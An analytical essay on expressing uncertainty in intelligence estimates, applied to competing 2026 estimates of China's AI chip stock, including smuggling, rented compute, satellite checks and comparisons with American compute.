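They also argue that nobody can score a vague forecast. An analyst who wrote of a "serious possibility" can claim afterwards to have meant whatever looks best. A number makes this much harder. The usual penalty, the Brier score, is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Comparing scores over many forecasts shows which analysts deserve more weight.

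Words with official definitions allow some scoring, but analysts must round their estimates to use them. If the real chance is p and the analyst reports q, the average penalty rises by (p − q)². Friedman and other co-authors found that rounding foreign-policy forecasts in this way makes them less accurate. The loss on a single forecast is often tiny, but the effect on a decision can be large. An analyst who thinks an attack has a 6% chance must call it "very unlikely", a term whose range has its midpoint at 12.5%, and the expected penalty rises by only 0.004. Suppose the attack would do 100 million dollars of damage and complete protection costs 10 million. Protection costs more than the expected damage of 6 million at a 6% chance, but less than the 12.5 million expected at 12.5%. The problem is worst for rare events. Friedman and Zeckhauser complain that "remote" could mean one in ten, one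 in a hundred or one in a million.

Ranges for quantities can also be scored. One standard penalty for a 90% range is its width plus 20 times the distance by which the true value falls outside it. In September 1961, the American estimate was 10 to 25 Soviet launchers, and the true number was four. If that estimate had been a 90% range, its penalty would have been 15 + 20 × 6, or 135. A range of 2 to 60 would have contained the true number, and its penalty would have been only 58. A range of 0 to 1,000 would also have contained it, but its penalty would have been 1,000, so analysts cannot score well simply by being vague.

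Sceptics reply that the evidence is too weak to support numbers. In a 2015 memorandum, the Defense Intelligence Agency told its analysts that it did not condone percentages for likelihood. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, quote this memorandum and a leading intelligence textbook by Mark Lowenthal, who warns that numbers convey "a degree of precision that does not exist". They identify three ways false precision might do harm. A leader who sees "65%" might take it for a scientific result and become more willing to act on weak evidence. The number might make good options look better, and bad ones worse, than they should. Or the leader might see no need to wait for more information. A separate worry is that analysts think about uncertainty in words, so making them use numbers is like asking them to write in a second language.

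The usual answer is that an analyst can use a number to state a belief precisely without claiming that the evidence is precise. When Morell said 60%, he was reporting his own opinion. Friedman and Zeckhauser add that a range doesn't avoid the problem, because a leader who has to decide will treat it as its midpoint.

That answer works for probabilities but not for stocks, where the leader may need to know the whole range. Words do not help either, because "many" can mean amounts that differ by a factor of 100. The realistic choice for a stock is between a bare figure and a figure with a range, and concern about false precision favours the range. The economist Charles Manski has long criticised policy analysts for reporting single figures with unwarranted certainty, and his criticism also supports giving a range.

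### Experiments with probabilities

Friedman and colleagues tested for the three harms among 208 students at the National War College, most of them senior American officers, and 1,458 people recruited online. Each person read about a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a plan to aid a foreign government's forces against insurgents. Some saw probabilities in words, such as "likely", and others saw the equivalent numbers, such as 65%. They then rated their support for acting and their support for waiting for more information, each on a seven-point scale. Another 199 officials at Air University, a second military college, read only one version of the hostage story.

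None of the three harms appeared. Online, numbers reduced support for action by an average of 0.45 points. At Air University, average support for action fell from 5.33 with words to 4.52 with numbers, while support for waiting rose from 3.14 to 4.11. At the War College, numbers made no clear difference to overall support for action, which fell by only 0.1 on average. But on the version of the hostage story that both groups of officials read, support at the War College fell by 0.92, much as it did at Air University. The evidence that numbers make officials more cautious about acting therefore comes mostly from one story.

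Part of the effect may also come from the researchers' translation of "likely" into 65%. In Wark's survey, policy officials most often took "probably" to mean 70%, and analysts 75%, so readers of the words may simply have pictured better odds than readers of the numbers. That would still be a reason to use numbers, since the words would have misled people, but it would not show that numbers make people think harder about risk.

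A second experiment gave the sceptics some support. Friedman and colleagues asked the War College students and 1,561 people online to estimate probabilities themselves. The 35 questions included whether Russia's economy grew in 2014 and whether Syria's president would be killed or leave the country within six months. People who know a little about a subject tend to be overconfident, and those who answered in numbers were more overconfident than those who chose from a list of seven phrases. The effect was strongest among those who were worst at the task. The researchers had predicted that this might happen because someone who is nearly certain but wants to leave a little room for doubt may write 95%, whereas "very likely" covers chances as low as 80%.

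Numbers may therefore help people who read estimates but encourage errors by those who write them. Training might correct these errors. In *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) worked with 1,894 national security officials and found that two minutes of training significantly improved how they assessed uncertainty.

Another option is to choose better words. *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, 2017) describes scales that researchers built from evidence of how people understand each phrase. Readers understood these scales better than the ones American and British intelligence agencies were using at the time.

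None of these experiments compared a single probability with a range. *The effects of presenting imprecise probabilities in intelligence forecasts* (Dieckmann, Mauro and Slovic, 2010) did so in three studies. Participants read mock intelligence forecasts that contained a written account of the evidence and either one probability or a range. They noticed the extra uncertainty in a range, and the written account seemed to sway them less when a range came with it. After learning what had happened, they tended to blame the forecaster less and trust the source more if the forecast had given a range. That is good for analysts, but it also gives them a reason to make their ranges too wide.

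In one of these studies, participants preferred a range when the probability was high and a single figure when it was low. Dieckmann's doctoral research, *Communicating Risk in Intelligence Forecasts* (2007), had found much the same. His participants read warnings of a fictional terrorist attack with a probability of either 5% or 20%, expressed in one of four formats: words, a percentage, a percentage with a range, or a frequency such as "20 out of 100". Readers given only words did not, on the whole, see more risk in the more likely attack. A plain percentage worked best. Readers found the range useful at 20% but much less so at 5%, and it affected their sense of risk less consistently than the plain percentage did. Dieckmann's explanation is that a pessimist can focus on the top of a range and an optimist on the bottom.

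Adding the written evidence to the warning raised people's sense of risk about as much as raising the probability from 5% to 20%. Across Dieckmann's research, people who were good with numbers relied more on the stated probability, and people who were less good with them relied more on the story. If an agency prints a careful number beside a vivid account of the threat, many readers may remember only the account.

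### Experiments with quantities

All of those studies concern the chance of an event. Weather forecasts are closer to estimates of a stock because they give amounts. *Probabilistic Interval Forecasts* (Grounds, Joslyn and Otsuka, 2017) found that people made better decisions with a range of values and a stated probability than with a single figure. Earlier work had shown this for university students, and the 2017 study found it in a much broader group, whatever their education. This directly supports giving ranges, although people have far more practice with temperatures than with missile counts and learn the next day whether the forecast was right.

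Önkal and Bolger (2004), in *Provider–user differences in perceived usefulness of forecasting formats*, compared a point figure with a directional judgement. They showed 102 business students in Turkey graphs of 50 weeks of prices and told them, falsely, that these were real shares. The students first made forecasts of their own. Then they received forecasts for a new set of shares and chose four to invest in. For each share they got a single price, a direction with a probability ("95% likely to rise"), a 50% range and a 95% range. They rated the usefulness of each format from 1 to 7, once before they learned how their shares had done and once after:

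| Format | Rating before results | Rating after results |
|---|---|---|
| 95% range | 5.52 | 5.33 |
| Direction with a probability | 5.21 | 5.06 |
| 50% range | 4.93 | 4.82 |
| Single price | 4.74 | 4.68 |

As forecasters, the students ranked the formats in the same order. They put the single price last every time, but they may have preferred the direction because it came with a probability, while the single price came with no sign of its uncertainty. The ratings are also opinions about usefulness, and every student saw all four formats together, so the experiment cannot show whether people invest better with a direction than with a figure.

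The ratings are not a very good guide to a format's value, either. For half of the shares, the directional forecast gave a probability of only 50%, which doesn't help anyone choose what to buy. Önkal and Bolger also secretly gave some students ranges half as wide as they should have been, and others ranges 50% wider than they should have been. The students found them all about equally useful, even though the widest were three times as wide as the narrowest. An official who sees one 90% range for a rival's missiles would probably have just as much trouble telling whether it was too narrow.

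The students' own 95% ranges contained the true price only 73% of the time. When they forecast direction, they gave an average probability of 70% and were right 61% of the time. The gap between their confidence and accuracy was smaller for direction, but they were still overconfident, so directional judgements do not eliminate overconfidence.

An experiment that answered this question for rival capabilities would give officials the same estimate in different forms, as a figure, a range or a direction, each with an equally clear statement of uncertainty. It would then have them make a decision with a known best answer. Neither of these two studies did that. Psychologists use "directionality" to mean the positive or negative slant of a phrase, which can confuse a search for such an experiment. For example, "there is some chance of an attack" and "an attack is doubtful" could both describe a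 20% probability, but the first draws attention to the attack and the second to its absence.

### What happens when other people repeat the estimate

In all these experiments, people read the forecast as the researchers wrote it. The sceptics' best remaining argument is that the range gets lost when people pass the forecast on. An official might read "500 launchers, with a 90% range of 200 to 1,250" and mention only the 500 in a meeting, and by the time the number reaches a speech, nobody remembers the range. Kent's colleagues feared this when they printed their warning in red across the tables.

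Words and directional judgements lose their qualifications as easily as figures lose their ranges. Someone who quotes "the Blanks very likely have fewer launchers" can drop "very likely", and "missile gap", a directional claim with no figure in it, spread through American politics without any reminder of how little the analysts knew. But a reader who hears only "500" may base a budget or a treaty proposal on it and will go wrong if the true number is 900, whereas a reader who hears only "fewer" will still be right.

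Leaders have their own reasons to keep the range. *Communicating Uncertainty*, in Issues in Science and Technology, points out that they need to know how firm their evidence is, because opponents may attack weaknesses they did not suspect. But it also recognises that some leaders exaggerate their confidence to win political arguments, and no format will prevent that.

A directional judgement can also leave out the size of the difference, which the decision may depend on. When General Stanley McChrystal asked Obama for 40,000 more soldiers in Afghanistan in 2009, he wrote that this offered "the best prospect for success". Friedman and colleagues object that an option can have the best chance of success and still not be worth the cost. McChrystal's statement would have been true whether the extra soldiers raised the chance of success from 10% to 12% or from 30% to 70%.

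Analysts can often avoid this by asking the official what amount would change the decision. If A's defences can cope with 3,000 warheads, the analysts can report that B very likely has fewer than 3,000 (an 86% chance on the widest range above). This gives the official a yes-or-no claim about the amount that matters, with a probability they can use directly. The disadvantage is that 3,000 is a fixed number, so errors that would partly cancel out in a comparison of two arsenals count in full.

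## How many AI chips does China have, and how uncertain is the answer?

In April 2026 ChinaTalk published two estimates of the computing power that Chinese AI companies can use. Zakaria counted the chips they could have obtained. His colleague Corvino (2026), in *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, worked backwards from the jobs those chips do. They compared results only after finishing, and both had arrived at about 2.8 million H100 equivalents, a far closer match than either had reason to expect.

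### Adding up the chips

Zakaria's total is a sum of four terms:

| Source of compute | Estimate (thousand H100e) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460 | 395–570 |
| Smuggled chips | 452 | 194–1,345 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904 | 560–1,100 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026 | 600–1,800 |
| Total | 2,842 | 1,800–4,800 |

Legal imports are the easiest to estimate. Nvidia and AMD are public companies, and after October 2022 Nvidia could legally sell China only models designed for that market, so analysts can trace those sales in company filings. Most of the remaining doubt concerns an older Nvidia chip, the A100, which the company sold worldwide. Zakaria thinks China bought about 198,000 of them, but he had to estimate China's share of total sales.

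Huawei accounts for more than three-quarters of the Chinese-made computing power, and nine smaller designers for the rest. Zakaria took the Huawei numbers from Epoch AI, which had combined the work of other analysts. Those analysts disagree, according to *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025). For 2025, the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated 152,000 of Huawei's older Ascend 910B and 653,000 of the faster 910C, while the broker Bernstein estimated 350,000 of each. Epoch AI gave more weight to SemiAnalysis, whose work was far more detailed, and estimated 530,000 H100e for the year, with a 90% range of 450,000 to 620,000. Bernstein's counts would give about 385,000, well below that range. You and colleagues also found no published 8-bit speed for the 910C, so they assumed it was twice the 16-bit speed.

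Rented chips are the largest part of the total and the hardest to estimate. Zakaria used tender documents and news reports to give each known overseas project a range of plausible sizes, then added up the projects in a Monte Carlo simulation. He also included a multiplier to account for undiscovered projects. The most important known project is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that involves the American firm Oracle and ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok.

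His range for the total is almost exactly what you get by adding up the four low ends (1.75 million) and then the four high ends (4.82 million), as if all four errors went the same way. Independent errors would add in quadrature. The ranges are lopsided, so the errors below and above the estimate need separate sums (in thousands of H100e):

below: √(65² + 258² + 344² + 426²) ≈ 609

above: √(110² + 893² + 196² + 774²) ≈ 1,203

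The total would then be between about 2.2 and 4.0 million, a range 40% narrower. This is rough, because quadrature works best for symmetrical errors.

Zakaria built the smuggling term in the same way. For 2024 he used an estimate by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and for 2025 he ran his own simulation. He then added the two years' low ends together and their high ends together. Epoch AI later combined the chip counts for the same two years in a simulation and got a 90% range of 191,000 to 1.01 million chips. Adding the ends would have given 140,000 to 1.16 million. The simulation's median was 378,000, although the two yearly medians add up to only 352,000, because the medians of lopsided quantities do not add up to the median of their total.

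The four errors are probably not independent. An analyst who underestimates how much Chinese buyers can hide will probably underestimate both smuggling and renting, which is a reason to prefer the wider range. But some errors offset each other. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) describes Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that bought Nvidia servers, installed them in South-East Asia and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese firms. American officials suspect that some of its chips ended up in China, which Megaspeed denies. In Zakaria's estimate, one of these chips counts as rented if it is in Malaysia and as smuggled if it is in China. If an analyst puts it in the wrong category, the total is still right because the two errors cancel.

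Smuggling and renting produce nearly all of the uncertainty above the estimate, so better information on legal imports would hardly reduce it. If Zakaria knew the smuggling term exactly, the upper limit in the independent case would fall from about 4.0 million to 3.65 million H100e, but knowing legal imports exactly would leave it at about 4.0 million. The low ends for legal imports and Chinese-made chips add up to 955,000 H100e, so China very probably has close to a million or more even before counting smuggled chips.

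### Working back from the workload

Corvino started with inference, estimating that it would take 237,000 H100e running continuously to serve every chatbot, recommendation feed, business application and surveillance system. The largest item, at 50,000, is companies that connect AI models to their own software. Chinese firms disclose little about this, so he estimated American use, partly from OpenAI's figures on its biggest customers, and took 40% of it. The 300 million casual users who send a few short queries a day need only about 1,000 H100e between them. He was least sure of the 45,000 he allowed for government surveillance, military and industrial uses.

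Chips that run models are not busy all the time, because people sleep and requests come in bursts. Corvino assumed that 55% of the installed ones are working at any moment:

237,000 ÷ 55% ≈ 431,000 H100e for inference

For training he began with a run of 2.788 million chip-hours that the Chinese company DeepSeek disclosed for its V3 model. He raised this by half, because he thinks Chinese labs have good reasons to understate their computing, and scaled it up to cover 20 labs and state bodies, failed experiments, and video and driving models. That made 298 million H100e-hours a year. He assumed that training clusters run for four months a year at 80% use, which gives 2,336 hours per chip:

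298 million ÷ 2,336 ≈ 128,000 H100e for training

The two add up to about 558,000 H100e, the fewest chips that could do the work. To get from there to everything China has bought, Corvino assumed that only 20% of the whole fleet is in use. The rest would be in transit, waiting for installation, between jobs or in reserve:

558,000 ÷ 20% ≈ 2.8 million H100e

Corvino's plausible range for fleet use is 10 to 30%, which gives totals from 5.6 million H100e at 10% down to 1.9 million at 30%. He writes that each percentage point moves the total by about 186,000 H100e, but that is the average over his range. Going from 10 to 11% removes about 500,000, while going from 29 to 30% removes only 64,000. Errors in the workload are also magnified, because each H100e of continuous inference becomes about nine in the total. If surveillance needs 20,000 more than he allowed, the total rises by about 180,000.

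Corvino's definition of the 20% also doesn't fit his calculation. He defines it as the share of all the chips China has bought that is "doing anything at a given moment". But the 558,000 includes idle capacity, because 45% of the inference chips are idle and the training cluster runs for only four months of the year. By his numbers, an average of about 271,000 H100e are working at any moment. Dividing that by 20% gives 1.4 million, half of his published answer. Getting 2.8 million requires the 20% to be the share of China's chips that belong to the minimum working fleet. Corvino based his range partly on conversations with other people, who may have had either meaning in mind.

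### How much does the match prove?

Zakaria thought the convergence suggested that he and Corvino were on the right track. Corvino cautioned that both could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel.

The two estimates match this closely mostly by luck. If both methods are unbiased, their errors are independent, and Corvino's 10 to 30% is a 90% range, the estimates would be within 5% of each other only about 9% of the time. If Corvino had estimated 2.2 or 3.5 million, Zakaria's count would be almost as well supported.

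Corvino's method can still catch a large mistake. If Zakaria had counted 10 million H100e, Corvino's workload would have occupied less than 6% of them, and something would clearly have been wrong. But the method is compatible with any count from 1.9 to 5.6 million, which covers nearly all of Zakaria's 90% range. The last step can also be reversed, by dividing the 558,000 chips the workload needs by the total count to get fleet use. A count of 2.8 million gives 20%. A count of 4.8 million gives 12%, and nothing in Corvino's evidence would show that the higher count was wrong.

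The 20% may also depend on the count, because estimating what share of chips is in use requires some idea of how many there are. If the people Corvino talked to had absorbed the usual guesses about China's chip stock, those guesses had already influenced his answer before he compared it with Zakaria's.

### Two routes to the number of smuggled chips

Later in April, Epoch AI published the smuggling estimate mentioned earlier, 660,000 H100e by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Its researchers reasoned that every smuggled chip has to leave a legitimate supply chain and reach a buyer in China, so they separately estimated how many chips smugglers diverted and how many they resold.

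The estimate of diverted chips starts from cases in indictments and news investigations, which total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Two cases make up almost 90% of this. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips, about 141,000 H100e. In the other, an Nvidia audit of Megaspeed could not find about 50,000 chips, or 111,000 H100e. Few of these allegations have been tested in court, so the model discounts them, and it allows for anything from none to all of Megaspeed's missing chips having reached China.

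Next the researchers divided by the share of smuggling that investigators detect:

smuggled chips = known cases × share that is real ÷ detection rate

The share of smuggling that investigators detect is the largest source of uncertainty. If 200,000 H100e of the known cases are real, the total is 2 million at a 10% detection rate and 250,000 at 80%. The central value of about 25% comes partly from research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, where detection rates are 25% and 33%. Epoch AI's page gives the range as 10 to 80% in the main text but 10 to 60% in a note. Using 60% as the upper limit would raise the low end of the estimate in this example from 250,000 to 333,000 and leave the high end unchanged.

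To estimate resale, the researchers followed CNAS and multiplied the number of vendors in China by the number of chips each one sells. Journalists had found between 70 and 100 vendors in 2024. Sales per vendor are much less certain, with a 95% range of 204 to 12,000 chips a year. The range for total sales also depends on how strongly errors in the vendors' sales are correlated. The researchers thought that full dependence made this range unrealistically wide and full independence made it unrealistically narrow, so they modelled a common shock to the whole market with some variation between vendors. Finally, they scaled the result up because about 18% of chips probably never pass through these vendors.

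| Route | Median (H100e) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Diversion | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Resale | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Combined | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The model combines the routes by drawing a value from each and averaging the two, with more weight on diversion. The average is very low only if both draws are low, which is less likely than one low draw, so the combined lower limit is higher than either route's. Because both routes' estimates are lopsided, the combined median is above 615,000, the midpoint of the two routes' medians.

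This treats the routes as two separate measurements of the same thing, with mostly independent errors. If you thought instead that one route was right and the other wrong, without knowing which, you would pick one at random for each draw, and the range would be roughly 200,000 to 1.9 million. The routes do share some evidence. Several brokers are on both lists, and Supermicro servers, which make up half of the diversion list, appear repeatedly in the Financial Times investigation that supplied much of the evidence on resale. The published range is probably somewhat too narrow.

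The agreement between the three smuggling estimates is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they are not independent. Zakaria built on the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI based its resale model on the CNAS method. The estimates differ mainly over which types of chip were smuggled. Epoch AI estimates 23% more smuggled chips than Zakaria and CNAS combined but 47% more H100e, because it thinks smugglers took more of Nvidia's newest generation, Blackwell, which is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100.

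News since April gives reasons both to lower and to raise the diversion estimate. Grunewald reports that Nvidia, after visiting more Megaspeed warehouses, now says it has identified "substantially" all of the missing chips. However, two of the eight data-centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited told reporters or officials that they did not have Megaspeed's servers. At a detection rate of 25%, removing one H100e from the list of cases lowers the estimated total by about three. But Grunewald also cites two people who say that one executive helped arrange shipments that brought about 240,000 banned Nvidia chips into China. That is more than all the chips on Epoch AI's list, although the two counts may overlap.

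### What trade records add

Customs statistics can be used to check for smuggling without relying on prosecutors or journalists. When Malaysia exports a server to China, both countries should record it. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

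Falsely labelling chips when they are exported would produce such a gap. In June 2026 Malaysian customs officers at Kuala Lumpur airport opened a shipment labelled "computer parts" and found 72 servers with AI chips worth about $13 million, according to The Next Web's *Malaysia intercepts $13M AI chip shipment bound for re-export* (2026). The buyer in China has less reason to lie, because selling export-controlled chips is legal there. But trade statistics often disagree for innocent reasons. For example, one country may leave out goods that only pass through a free-trade zone, while the other counts them. Juniewicz claims only that the pattern is consistent with smuggling.

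At the prices in Epoch AI's list of cases, the missing $3.2 billion would buy roughly 140,000 to 210,000 H100e. If all of it was smuggled AI servers, this one route carried the equivalent of between a fifth and a third of Epoch AI's median estimate. That makes a total of several hundred thousand more plausible, but it doesn't give an upper limit, since smugglers also use other countries and can falsify the Chinese paperwork too.

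Searching public documents for individual chips finds almost nothing by comparison. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, went through six months of government records. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* reports that C4ADS found 56 chips worth $1.7 million that research institutions had bought, and another $13.4 million of Nvidia chips in trade data for 2022 to 2025 that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. C4ADS thinks its findings "almost certainly understate" the real amount. The $13.4 million is less than 0.5% of the gap in the Malaysian records, so an analyst who counted only chips named in documents would miss nearly all of them.

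### Looking for the chips from above

Large data centres are visible from space. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) studies one of China's largest, in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye counted the cooling towers and chillers on each roof and worked out how much heat the equipment could remove. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so the cooling capacity shows how much power the servers can draw. Buildings in one part of the site had very little cooling, so Cottier and Bye left them out as unsuitable for AI chips.

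Four buildings remained. Three of them showed signs of operation, such as water vapour above a cooling tower and coloured "ghosts" in the images where fans were turning. The chip estimate is based on which chips Huawei had available when each building opened, assuming four months from sale to use. It comes to about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs, or 81,000 H100e in total. The 90% range is 36,000 to 141,000, so the upper limit is almost four times the lower one even though the roofs were clearly visible.

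The site is a limited check on Zakaria's total. Cottier and Bye calculate that it uses 11% of all the 910Cs Huawei has sold, which is plausible for a flagship site. If the buildings had needed more chips than Huawei had made, that would have cast doubt on the sales figures. But the types of chip came from Epoch AI's sales estimates, so only the power and the number of buildings are new evidence.

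By Zakaria's figures, about 1.8 million H100e are physically inside China, enough to fill 22 sites like Horinger. After a broad search of the main Chinese hubs, Cottier and Bye thought that only two other data centres were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. The remaining chips may be in smaller buildings, in warehouses or in places nobody has identified, or there may be fewer of them than Zakaria thinks. Satellite images are not yet enough to determine which. In a note on similar data, the Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds because they include only verified systems.

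If China's stock doubles every year, the chips it bought in the last four months make up about a fifth of the total. Given the four-month delay, the other four-fifths should already be installed. Corvino's minimum working fleet is only 20% of the total, so around 60% would be installed but not needed for the work he counted. Either China has many idle chips, Corvino missed a lot of work, or the stock is smaller than 2.8 million.

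The answer also depends on the date. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* tracks the site building by building. In March 2026, shortly before Zakaria published, one building was running, with 19,000 H100 equivalents, and by August three were. A fourth should bring the site to 104,000 H100 equivalents by the end of December.

### China's own total

The Chinese government publishes totals for computing power, which might seem to make all this unnecessary. A reader who commented on Zakaria's article linked to a government speech and gave its figure for China's AI computing at the end of 2025 as 1,590,000 petaflops. A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second. The comment does not mention the precision, which is the number of bits that the chip uses for each number it handles. Chips are much faster at low precision, so the same official total can mean very different numbers of chips:

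| Precision of the official figure | Speed of one H100 (petaflops) | Chinese total (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 1.98 | 0.8 million |
| 16-bit | 0.99 | 1.6 million |
| 32-bit | 0.067 | 24 million |

The last row is impossible, because Zakaria cites an Epoch AI estimate that the leading chip designers have sold 20 million H100e worldwide. The 16-bit reading is close to his 1.8 million for chips inside China, which is the right comparison if the government leaves out chips rented abroad. At 8 bits, the official total would be less than half of his. An analyst who assumes the speech meant 16 bits because that fits Zakaria's count cannot then use the match to confirm the count. It is also unclear whether officials count smuggled chips. Without them, Zakaria's figure for chips inside China falls to about 1.4 million.

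Other official figures do state a precision. Hanso (2025), in *More Than Meets the AI*, quotes a national target for 2025 of 300 exaflops, or 300,000 petaflops, at 32 bits. The number is less than a fifth of the one in the speech, but reaching it at that precision would take about 4.5 million H100s. The target covers all of the country's computing, including supercomputers and ordinary data centres, so nobody can convert it into a number of AI chips.

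Operations per second, even at a stated numerical precision, don't account for memory or the links between chips. In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced an index of inference performance that includes both. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that on this index, the capacity to run AI agents, which work through long tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while capacity in 8-bit operations grew 2.6-fold.

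### Estimates from late 2026

Newer estimates are much higher. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (October 2026), a Russian report that cites the South China Morning Post, gives an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. The institute put China's compute at 4.6 million H100e, including about 1 million rented abroad. It forecast a total of 8.8 million in 2027, with rented chips alone reaching 2.8 million by the end of that year. Anyone who searches for "2.8 million" and China will now find two unrelated quantities, Zakaria's total for early 2026 and the forecast for rented chips at the end of 2027.

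ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* (November 2026) uses a new model to estimate that rented chips provide about a fifth of China's compute, compared with more than a third in April, and that large rented clusters amount to about 1.2 million H100e. If those clusters make up nearly all of the rented chips, China's total is about 6 million H100e, 30% above the Institute for Progress figure.

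The fall from a third to a fifth does not mean that Chinese companies are renting less. According to ChinaTalk, data centres with probable Chinese tenants in Johor and in Batam, Indonesia, added about 700,000 H100e between January and October. If Zakaria's 1.03 million had been right at the start of the year, the rented total should now be about 1.7 million. A total of 1.2 million implies that it started the year near 500,000, below his 90% range. His April figure was therefore too high, unless Chinese companies gave up many rented chips elsewhere or the new model counts more narrowly.

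ChinaTalk has also changed its view of how Chinese companies can use rented chips. In April Zakaria thought the delay in sending data over long distances would probably prevent the companies from using them for large-scale training, and a reader disagreed. The November article counts rented chips as a third of the compute China can use to train its most advanced models. It cites an analysis suggesting that six leading models from four Chinese labs show signs of Blackwell chips, which those labs can get only by renting or smuggling.

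The estimates agree more closely on the share of China's compute that comes from smuggled and rented chips. Grunewald put it at almost half in November, and Zakaria's April figures imply 52%. But if ChinaTalk's new estimate of the rented share is right, Grunewald's combined figure can be right only if smuggled chips make up more than a quarter of China's compute.

These disagreements cast little doubt on the claim that China's stock is growing. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 880,000 H100e in 2026, and the sites in Johor and Batam had added another 700,000 by October. The stock could have shrunk over those ten months only if well over a million H100e had burnt out or gone to other customers.

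## Which comparisons of American and Chinese compute hold up?

China's stock of AI computing power is growing, but so are other countries' stocks. In 2026 researchers published three figures for China's share of the world total: just over 5%, about 10% and about an eighth. The figures differ mostly in which chips are included, and the United States is far ahead in all three.

### Who has more?

The lowest figure comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), which covers the Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips that Chinese companies had bought by the end of 2025. It leaves out smuggled chips, rented chips and those of smaller Chinese designers. Adding these back one at a time, with Zakaria's numbers and his world total of 20 million H100e, gives the higher shares:

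| Chips counted | Million H100e | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports and Huawei chips | 1.16 | 6% |
| Plus other Chinese designers | 1.36 | 7% |
| Plus smuggled chips | 1.82 | 9% |
| Plus chips rented abroad | 2.84 | 14% |

Zakaria took many of his counts from Epoch AI, which helps explain why the first row is close to Epoch AI's 5%. He calls the last row about an eighth, but it is closer to a seventh.

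In October Epoch AI used customs records and domestic production to estimate where chips had ended up since 2022. It put 72% of the compute in the United States and about 10% in China. This is a count by location, so the fair comparison is with the third row, which for China also includes only chips inside the country. The comparison is rough because customs records omit undeclared smuggled chips and the two counts cover different periods.

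Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. That is about 14.2 million H100e, or five times Zakaria's figure for China, without counting any other American owner. Google alone had around 5 million, slightly more than the top of Zakaria's range for all Chinese companies combined.

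Some chips are counted in both totals because Chinese companies can rent them from American ones. If the five American companies own every chip that Chinese companies rent, removing those chips from the American total leaves 13.2 million against 2.84 million, a lead of 4.6 to one. At the upper end of all Zakaria's ranges, the lead falls to 12.4 million against 4.8 million, or 2.6 to one.

The number of chips Zakaria must have missed for China to draw level depends on where those chips are. If Chinese companies rent them from the five American companies, each one counts twice, because it has to be added to the Chinese total and subtracted from the American one. He would then need to have missed 5.2 million H100e, a quarter of everything the leading designers had sold, and China would draw level at about 8 million, 2.8 times his estimate for China. If the missing chips came from anywhere else,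 he would need to have missed twice as many.

Company spending can be compared without counting chips, so it provides a separate check. McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, reports that American cloud companies were investing seven times as much in AI data centres as their Chinese counterparts. The largest sites also show an American lead. Huawei's site at Horinger has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, or about 12% at the top of the estimated range.

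It is much less clear whether China's share is rising or falling. The autumn estimates of China's stock are 4.6 million and about 6 million H100e. If the world had about 40 million by then, China's share was between 12 and 15%, compared with 14% at the start of the year. Dividing 6 million by Zakaria's world total would give 30%, but that total is for the end of 2025, and Nvidia alone should ship another 23 million H100e in 2026. Epoch AI finds that the share Chinese companies own has fallen over time, but its figure excludes smuggling and renting, which grew. Future plans are even harder to compare. The Federal Reserve left China out of its chart of planned AI clusters because it had too little information.

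### Operations or memory?

All these totals measure arithmetic speed. When a chip runs a finished model, memory bandwidth, the rate at which it can move data in and out of memory, often limits its speed. As with dollars and roubles, the choice of unit could make one side look stronger.

Nvidia's H20 is the best test because it combines slow arithmetic with fast memory. If each of China's nearly 1.5 million H20s counts as a full H100 instead of about 15% of one, China's total rises from 2.84 million to 4.1 million H100 equivalents.

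The American total would also be smaller on the same measure. Nvidia's B300 has about twice the memory bandwidth of an H100 but at least 2.5 times its arithmetic speed, so it counts for about a fifth less when measured by bandwidth. Taking a fifth off all 13.2 million American H100e leaves 10.6 million, and the American lead falls from 4.6 to one to 2.6 to one. The United States is still well ahead, but the size of its lead depends heavily on the measure used.

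The comparison of this year's production passes the same test. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 750,000 chips with a bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes a second, 430,000 with 3.2 and 320,000 with 4, for a total of about 3.9 million terabytes a second. Nvidia's 5.9 million chips would have at least 47 million if they were all as fast as a B300. Huawei's output is therefore about 8% of Nvidia's by bandwidth, compared with 4% by arithmetic speed.

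Other rankings do change with the unit:

- **Sources of chips inside China.** Chinese-made chips provide twice as much compute as legal imports in H100e. If each H20 counts as an H100, legal imports provide almost twice as much as Chinese-made chips.
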